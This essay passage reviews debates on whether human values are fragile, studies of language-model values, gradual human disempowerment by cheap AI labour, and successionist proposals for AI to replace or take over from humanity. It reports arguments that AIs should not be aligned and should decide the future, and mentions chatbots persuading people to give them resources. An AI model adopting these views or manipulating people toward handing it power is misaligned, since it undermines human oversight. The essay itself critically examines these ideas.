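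Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive. Someone would still have to explain when and why the two sets of values diverge. The restaurant owner could do better by also counting how many customers return, but nobody knows how many such corrections a machine's values would need before the remaining errors stopped mattering.

### The books he once believed

Yudkowsky understands why people find his conclusion narrow-minded. As a child he read science fiction in which provincial villains enslave aliens for not looking human, or enslave AIs because they assume silicon can't be conscious. The heroes know that a mind doesn't have to be just like ours to be worth embracing, and Yudkowsky writes that he "once believed" these books.

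As a teenager in the 1990s, he went further than the books did. He expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it, so he wanted people to build one as soon as possible. By the early 2000s he had decided that a machine would do what was right only if its makers managed to give it the right goals. Some of the objections he answers in 2009 are close to his earlier view, such as the objection that a superintelligence would surely notice its own mistake.

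He still shares the heroes' sympathy for strange minds, but he now says that the wish to embrace them is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser would not share. He suspects that people who say we should let the future go its own way are picturing only futures they would like, such as peculiar and beautiful alien worlds. If they pictured a universe full of paperclips, they might discover that they had preferences about the future.

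This is a fair criticism of much of the fiction. Andrew Martin has a metal body, but he is fond of a little girl. Kent Fowler turns into an animal on Jupiter and returns to tell other people how good it is. Karellen has horns and a barbed tail, but he hates cruelty. These characters are strange mostly in their bodies, and readers already share their motives. Such stories make a strong case against judging minds by their bodies, but they can't show that we should welcome a mind with really different motives, because they seldom contain one.

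Yudkowsky accepts that our morals could improve, but insists that an improvement needs a standard and that the standard has to come from somewhere. Stapledon's offer to rank better Martians above man has the same difficulty.

### Averaging and multiplying

An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to work. Suppose human values have ten parts, and we score each part from 0 to 1 by how much of it a successor keeps. There are two simple ways to combine the scores.

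| What the successor keeps | Average of the ten | Product of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of every value | 0.9 | about 0.35 |
| Nine values in full, and none of the tenth | 0.9 | 0 |

If we average how much of each part survives, both successors keep nine tenths of what matters, and there is little to worry about. If we multiply instead, the successor that gets everything slightly wrong loses about two thirds of the value, and the one that lacks a single part loses all of it.

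The argument depends on whether human value is closer to the average of its parts or to their product. A ten-day holiday with one wet day is still nine tenths of a good holiday, which is roughly how an average works. With a product, one failed part can ruin the whole, just as a key with one of its ten cuts wrong doesn't open the door.

Losing one thing people value would make the rest worthless in some cases but not in others. If our successors had no sense of humour, their lives would be poorer, but music and affection would still be worth having. If they had no consciousness, there would be nobody for music and affection to please. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that some losses would be fatal and others would not, but he still has to say which are which.

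The 0 in the table is also more trustworthy than the 0.35, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts the values. Suppose someone decides that friendship is two values, loyalty and companionship, and splits the other nine in the same way. With twenty values at 90%, the product drops to about 0.12, although nothing in the world has changed. But if one essential part is missing, the product is zero whether the list has ten entries or twenty.

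### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) use multiplication to address a different question. If humanity survives and nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best possible outcome, how much of that outcome's value would people get anyway? They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than half as much as the best one.

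Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a world that most readers would accept at once. A hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Even this world, they argue, could miss most of what it might have achieved, through mistakes that could leave its people perfectly content. Its people might own conscious digital minds and treat them as software. They might design their descendants to be blissful at the cost of knowledge and friendship, or refuse to do so when bliss was all that mattered. They might also settle too few planets.

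To show how one flaw can do so much damage, they model the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Six factors can average 0.78 and still multiply to 0.021 if one of them is very low. Forethought's *better futures*, a longer document that includes the same essay, gives results for five factors. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and only one in a thousand exceeds about 0.48.

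Much of this follows from the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that treats its animals well may also be more likely to treat its digital minds well. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the expected value would be one sixth, more than five times as high. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because the product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. And one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's own comparisons suggests that a single flaw does less damage than a strict product implies. They describe a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, and say that her wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives, which is a great loss but still leaves her with a life worth a lot.

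Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask on which moral views a great future is easy to reach. They call a view "easygoing" if many different futures are nearly the best by its standards, and "fussy" if only a few are. On some of the fussiest views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. With about twenty billion galaxies within reach, a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would then achieve only one part in twenty billion of the possible value. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

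The people in that perfect society would have nothing to complain about. A commenter in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, apparently Moorhouse himself, cautions that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren. Our own world with all the pain removed might also be worth only a tiny fraction. In his essay, Yudkowsky fears empty futures, whereas the futures in Moorhouse's work with MacAskill may be delightful places to live.

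People may still have a good chance of hitting a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes: very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. MacAskill had once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in this second essay first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, which he revised after more thought to between 5% and 10%.

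His hope is limited because people might have different ultimate aims. Most people now agree that health and money are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so we can infer little from this agreement about what people want in the end. The essay compares people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together but may not be after a hundred miles. The essay argues that trade and compromise between people who agree in part offer more hope.

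### Other people's values

Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the fragility argument to the walkers. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience for ever, or with living in a machine that supplies only the feelings of success. On Yudkowsky's account, acting on these views would destroy nearly everything of value. If his friends still held them after careful thought, they would be roughly equivalent to the paperclip maximiser from Yudkowsky's point of view.

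Small differences in values may be enough to make people want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, taking suffering into account, while negative utilitarians care mainly about getting rid of suffering. Both have the same kind of body, read the same blogs and give to many of the same charities. But if they could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might be satisfied with nothing at all. Selfish people differ even more simply, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Carlsmith follows this reasoning until a person can't trust even herself after reading a book or falling in love, because her values may have shifted a little.

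Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky or accept it himself. He thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser. But anyone who agrees has to say which part of the argument fails for humans. A common answer is that people would agree with each other if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith points out that this is a strong and convenient claim about human psychology, and that nobody has yet defended it properly.

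A better answer may be to distinguish missing values from distorted ones. Hardly anyone completely lacks any of the values Yudkowsky lists. Even a person who would enter the experience machine usually enjoys learning and minds being lied to, but she gives these less weight than Yudkowsky does. We can therefore learn little about her from the three minds in his essay. Only the argument from Goodhart's law applies, and only if somebody gets enough power to pursue one set of values to the limit.

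Carlsmith draws a similar lesson. Humans have never shared exactly the same values, and they manage to live together partly because no one can impose their own on everyone else. So part of the danger is giving all the power to a single mind. But he doesn't think dividing the power solves the problem. A world run by many machines with different goals, such as making staples or drawing pins, would be little better for us than a world run by one. Someone who cares about people must hold enough power to protect them.

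### Whether the argument condemns our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) extends the same worry to the future. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. As Hanson summarises them, we can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how it was trained. Evolution shaped people to seek nourishment, for example, but no one could easily have predicted that they would invent a calorie-free sweetener. They also argue that minds that feel joy or embody anything of value are rare, so training is unlikely to produce one.

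Hanson objects that this argument proves too much, because our descendants will also change, through culture and selection, in ways we can't foresee. If unpredictable change leads to worthless and murderous minds, we should expect our great-grandchildren to be worthless and murderous, and should try to prevent them. One reply he considers is that AI will change faster, but he sees no reason to care about speed when faster minds also live through more events. Another is that human desires are less pliable than a machine's, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare.

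A reply under the review, evidently from one of the book's authors, compares values to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, but not every change to an engine will break it. A mechanic who understands the engine can improve it, though random changes to the blueprint will certainly make it fail. On this view, good things will last because beings who enjoy life will deliberately make others who enjoy life. Hanson asked whether such knowledgeable changes were really more feasible for our descendants than for AI.

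The comparison with engines doesn't answer this question, because nobody understands human culture as a mechanic understands an engine, and most cultural change happens without anyone steering it. But history gives some reason to think the two cases differ. Over the past thousand years, people have changed their minds about kings, God, slavery and sex, but as far as anyone can tell, people in every society have still gotten bored and cared whether their friends were real. Children are born with these traits, and culture builds on them. The pliability Hanson points to is real, but it has mostly not affected the traits that matter in Yudkowsky's examples.

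This is less help over a very long period, particularly if people start to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky could accept that. He never said that human descendants were safe, and his essay warns against loosening our grip on the future in general. Hanson's objection will trouble someone who is confident that distant descendants would be fine without steering but thinks that machines would not. Someone who is worried about both can hold the fragility argument without contradiction. Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, are often worried about neither.

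### What models learn from human writing

The 2009 argument concerned machines whose goals might have no human origin, but language models learn from what people have written about the things they love, fear and regret. Reading alone did not make Zelazny's Frost human, and researchers have begun to test whether language models have acquired human values or only represent them.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) calls the question unsettled and summarises an influential 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues. They modelled the preferences of language models by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model seems to prefer it, while allowing for some randomness in the choices. The utilities fitted the preferences of larger models better, which suggests that larger models have more consistent preferences. Many people had not expected this. But consistent preferences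 need not resemble human ones, since a paperclip maximiser would also have highly consistent preferences.

The evidence that models can represent human values is strong. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, prompted leading models to adopt particular values and then gave them psychological questionnaires totalling more than five million questions. In people, some values tend to go together and others conflict, and values are linked to behaviour in regular ways. The prompted models reproduced both patterns closely. This shows that the models can answer as a person with certain values would, but not that they have values of their own, since they took on these values when prompted.

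*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what the models favour. It compares the answers of 106 models, each given 150,000 queries, with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The people were spread widely, while the models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range or outside it. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other (at most 0.484 on the paper's scale). Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

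The human group nearest the centre of the cluster was also the rarest, with about a tenth of the respondents. Its members scored high on power, independence and stimulation, Schwartz's term for novelty and excitement. If the answers mean what they seem to mean, the models still value novelty, which Yudkowsky thought a machine might easily not do.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have values, but they define values as a stable pattern of preference in a model's judgements. A model could meet this definition without caring about anything. Some of their evidence for stability also comes from a test that has little to do with values, in which two models repeatedly gave the same wrong answers when guessing which emoji belonged with a tweet. They attribute the narrow cluster to companies that deliberately train their models to be steady and controllable. The models' preferences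 may therefore reflect what a few companies wanted from a product as much as what humanity wrote.

The study's most directly relevant results come from trying to change the models. A prompt was enough to shift some values, while others returned to where they had been unless the researchers altered the model itself. A preference looks like part of a role if adding a sentence to the instructions removes it, and more like something the model has if it persists, though a bad habit can be just as hard to change.

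If these results hold up, they weaken one reason to expect that machines will lack a whole part of human value, because a model trained on our writing has at least been exposed to every part. They do much less to address the worry about distortion. The models fall measurably to one side of every human population, and a questionnaire can't show whether that small displacement would matter in a far more powerful system, or whether the models' professed taste for novelty is real. A person would get bored long before finishing 150,000 questions, but if each query started afresh, a model would have had no earlier questions to be bored by.

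## Machine successors in the present debate: competition, replacement and deliberate handover

"Value is Fragile" is about what the future would be worth if something with the wrong values controlled it. Yudkowsky says little there about how such a thing would come to power. In the stories, successors usually gain power through a plague, an invasion or one man's order. Writers on AI now also worry about a slower route, in which people lose their influence without being attacked, because machines do their work more cheaply. Some technologists want humanity to give up its place deliberately.

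### The last thing to outsource

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the slow route in a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution". He gave two scenarios in which evolution, having produced creatures who love and joke, goes on to produce something worse.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people have copied their minds into computers and can rearrange the copies. A woman who is bad at arithmetic stops doing it and rents a module that does it better, then rents one for language and later one for making decisions. Each module makes her more competitive, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. The most efficient arrangement may be a collection of standard modules trading with one another, with no person left for them to serve. Bostrom thought such a collection might not be conscious, even if the minds it replaced had been.

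In his other scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up everything except work. Humour, dancing and art may have helped our ancestors to win mates and allies. If these activities no longer give an advantage, minds that spend time on them will be outcompeted by minds that spend it improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the emptiest version of this future a "Disneyland without children", a society full of economic and technical marvels with nobody in it to enjoy them. The machines of Regis III also ended up with nobody among them to enjoy anything, and they had produced far less.

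His remedy in 2004 was a singleton, his term for a single authority at the top of the world order, which could be a democratic government, a machine or a dictator. It could subsidise the activities that make life worth living, so that people who cared about them no longer fell behind, but it would have to start while those people still had some influence. It would also bring back the danger in Williamson's story of an authority that has no rivals and that nobody can correct.

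### Institutions that need people

Bostrom's outsourcers depend on technology that does not exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only cheap AI labour and the institutions we already have. People control these institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people's interests because they depend on people to function. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs staff, and a song or a belief spreads only if people repeat it.

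Suppose a cannery pays for the only clinic in a small town because sick workers can't gut fish. The owner says she cares about the town's health, and perhaps she does. Then she buys machines that gut fish. A few years later the clinic roof needs mending, money is short, and the clinic closes. Nobody has become crueller, but much of the clinic's value to the cannery had always been instrumental, and no one could tell how much until the workers left.

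Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue. A government with oil money can pay its police without taxing its citizens, so the citizens have less to bargain with. The comparison is useful, though Norway found oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions by then, which suggests that such institutions can last if people build them early enough. However, Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so Norway does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

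Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters and customers could keep restraining companies, because economic power shapes both politics and culture. If machines earn most of the money, the firms that own them can pay for political campaigns and produce films. Making each AI obedient would not be enough, because an obedient AI in a cannery would still help its owner undercut every cannery that employed people.

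*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) calculates how much people can gain when several AIs compete for their cooperation and only one can have it. If the winner produces κ and each of the others produces κθ, where θ is a fraction, competition can raise people's share of the winner's output as high as 1 − θ. For example, if the winner makes 100 and the losers make 70, an AI will give people up to 30 to be the winner. If the losers make 99, it will give at most 1. Adding more bidders gets people the full value of their cooperation, but cannot stop that value from falling to zero as AIs stop depending on them.

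*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and a public that never challenges the machines. People are speaking out. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a congresswoman who responded by demanding a pause in frontier development. So the drift is not inevitable. But strikes work only while the strikers' labour is needed, so people who wait until they are unemployed to object will have lost one of their better ways to resist.

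*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also starts from selection but reaches a more cheerful conclusion. Animals want to dominate, it argues, because their ancestors had to compete for resources, whereas AI systems spread by satisfying their users. We should therefore expect AI systems to be submissive, even sycophantic, and not to want to enslave anyone. This seems a fair account of why people choose one chatbot over another. But the cannery's machines did not want to enslave anyone either, and what counts as useful depends on who is choosing. Once the customer is a firm run by other machines, selection for usefulness favours whatever helps that firm.

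### Can a machine compete without changing?

A machine might foresee that competition would erode its values and prevent this. Suppose only one of two rival AI-run companies aims to benefit people. If it spends a tenth of its profits on parks every year, it will grow more slowly than its rival and may eventually disappear. But it could behave exactly like its rival for a century, grow just as fast, and build the parks afterwards. Animals never had this option, because they cannot ensure that their descendants will keep to a plan. A machine might be able to copy its goals exactly. If so, competition would change what machines do for a time but not their final goals.

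This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that competition must destroy values, but the dispute depends on how easily a machine can keep its goals. A company that cares about its goals has to check each new design before adopting it, which causes a delay, perhaps a tiny one, in every generation. A company that doesn't care what goals its successors have can adopt any improvement at once.

Postponement also suits some values better than others. A company could put off building parks for a century, but it couldn't put off feeding people that long. If it postponed all its kindness, it might still care about human beings after they had all died. It would also need to know when the race was over, since the first company to start building parks while it still had rivals would fall behind again.

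*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a group that values many human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so advances in blackmail technology favour groups that do not value them. Good goals could therefore be a handicap in this way too, even if they were perfectly preserved.

A model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) helps to settle when stable goals would be enough. It starts with a population of AIs, some more aligned with people than others, and follows them after human control ends. If a self-directed type grows fastest, it gains ground on all the aligned types, and it gains faster the more AI generations there are per human generation. But selection can only act on types that exist, so if nobody has built a self-directed AI and copying never produces one, the population settles on the least aligned type it does contain.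 Even with stable goals, then, we are only about as safe as the least aligned AI in circulation allows, and one careless laboratory could add a worse one.

The model's remedy is for people to keep offering benefits that favour the aligned types. That works only as long as people have something the AIs want, and the bidding example gives us reason to doubt that they will.

### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was cheerful about much the same prospect in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to become as complex as we are and then to surpass us. People would benefit from their work for a while, but eventually the machines would seek their own fortunes, like grown children, and humans, their aged parents, would fade away. He thought little need be lost, since the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us.

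Moravec promises a record there, like the one Asimov's AC kept. The word "children" makes it sound like more, because we expect children to be fond of their parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, relies on the same expectation when he says that we guide our children rather than control them, and that AI will be no different. But nobody yet knows how to ensure that a machine starts with what parents can take for granted in a human child. Besides, most parents who let their children go their own way would still object to being turned out of their home by them.

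### The worthy successor

Successionists go further than Moravec, who mostly described what he thought would happen. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the goal of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life.

In his essays, Faggella gives two main requirements for a successor. It must be conscious, since otherwise nothing would matter to it. It must also be autopoietic, a term biologists use for a system that makes and maintains itself and Faggella uses for a mind that keeps developing new powers and new kinds of value. The successionist movement adds moral insight to these requirements. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that successionists believe AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that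 it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. They are prepared to accept the end of the human species and to give up human values as the standard for judging what comes next.

Some of the heirs in this report would meet the criteria on this short list. Clarke's Overmind is apparently conscious, it grows, and no human is in a position to deny that it is wise. Stapledon's Great Brains would fail only on moral insight, which they lack until they finish experimenting on their captives. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a longer list of what he would want from AI successors. He would be more willing to accept them if they had art, science, philosophy and curiosity, and if they were clearly distinct individuals, which the Overmind is not. He notes that some of these traits would develop whatever the AI's goal, since even a paperclip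 maximiser would want to study physics, but that music might not.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that humanity carries the flame of consciousness but may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread that flame further and generate kinds of bliss we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

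Over drinks afterwards, the guests turned out to want different things. Some hoped humanity would continue in a much altered form. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, though he accepted that only a select group would make the transition. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the question of who would own the computers that the merged minds ran on. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive at all. AIs had learned from human writing, he said, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

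Zelazny's Frost had also read every surviving human book, and that was not enough. The researcher may still be right about future machines, but we cannot establish that from their training text. If the machines are not conscious, the result is Bostrom's empty Disneyland, which does not meet Faggella's first requirement at all. Successionists should therefore be among the people most worried about what today's competition will produce.

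It is hard to say how many people hold these views. Samuel writes that the views are becoming highly influential, and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were at the event. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks the believers are few but occupy "stations of great influence". In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over.

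### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered an explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* in October 2025. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so people who build AI are uncomfortable when they know the arguments that it may be disastrous. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, and the thought of extinction fills people with dread. Nobody wants to be on the wrong side of history, and we have learned from the last few centuries that technical progress usually makes life better.

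Kulveit expects people to keep recombining ideas until some combination relieves all this discomfort at once. It would have to let the builder believe that he is a hero, that history is on his side and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of that, and its ingredients already existed: contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the extension of campaigns against prejudice to machines, Moravec's idea of machines as our children, and the belief that history has a direction. The pressure to find such relief should be greatest on people who work closest to the technology.

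Kulveit gives a plausible account of why a tired engineer might find the view attractive, but he gives no reason to think it false and says he is leaving truth aside. One reader replied that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit conceded part of this, saying he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas of doom.

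### More valuable to whom?

His actual objections are in an appendix. The most damaging is that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be good, but act on the bolder claim that whatever succession we get if we do nothing will be good. Faggella's requirements support only the modest claim, and the first half of the present debate gives strong reasons against the bolder one.

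Kulveit adds that people are nowhere near the limits of their wisdom, individually or collectively, and that a wiser humanity could decide later. If humanity went extinct, it could not reconsider. Most people also want their children to inherit the world, so the most likely ways to replace them are force and trickery.

Samuel's objection is more philosophical. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and we are valuable to ourselves. This counts against any claim to rank species from a cosmic vantage point. But a successionist can accept the principle and answer that a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life would have value to it. Even so, people would not have to make way for it, just as loving a second child gives parents no reason to get rid of the first.

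Samuel also admits a weakness on her own side. Humans have always been changing (the farm diet, for example, reshaped our jaws), so a humanism that defends people exactly as they are now has no good answer about which changes to accept. Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, imagines Nietzsche, Turing, Teilhard de Chardin and Shakespeare fighting over the long-term future, and finds only Shakespeare's future "not obviously horrible". Many readers will agree with him, but the people who went for drinks with Faggella evidently would not, and Hoel's image gives them no reason to change their minds.

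### Handing over decisions, with conditions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends a position that is easy to confuse with successionism. The writer wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions eventually, but humans need not disappear. They could keep the solar system and run it as they liked, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The writer also says that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad.

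It therefore sets conditions for any general handover. We should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, perhaps from examining their internal workings. They should be far more intelligent than we are, good at philosophy, and willing to change their values in response to reasons, but their preferences should otherwise be stable. They should also have a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as in running a company, and then spend a period advising the people who make the large decisions.

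The case for a deliberate handover is that people are not very good at moral judgment. Nearly every past society did things that we now find appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Most future minds may be digital, and people could easily neglect them. If there are moral truths, the AIs should find and follow them. If there are none, they should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the support it would have after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without such guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future.

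The essay also considers the slow route. Over a long enough time, it says, human values will drift towards whatever spreads best unless somebody locks them in, and locking in the values of any one century would be terrible. So changing values are no special objection to reflective AIs, whose values would at least change for reasons.

Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to electing representatives, but voters can dismiss a representative, and none of the conditions requires that people be able to take the power back. The tests also examine only the values an AI has before the handover, although under the proposal it should go on revising them afterward. Hip Barrows's plan has the same problem, because he wanted Gerry's heirs to replace his ethics when they outgrew it.

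It would also be hard to recognise moral progress in a mind much cleverer than ours. An AI that reached a conclusion no human had ever accepted might have made a discovery or a mistake, and it could probably persuade us either way. Kulveit warns against confusing success at persuasion with success at moral philosophy, and mentions that some versions of ChatGPT have already talked people into giving them resources. Bentham's Bulldog answers that once we are confident of an AI's philosophical ability, we can ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true. This answer depends almost entirely on how we became confident, which the essay leaves for later instalments.

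One of its suggestions is to hand decisions to several AIs from different developers, on condition that they reach a consensus, so that no single company can seize power. This might help, because agreement between minds with separate origins would be some evidence that they had found something real. But the models that Zhang and colleagues questioned gave strikingly similar answers, so a consensus might show only that the AIs had been trained in similar ways.
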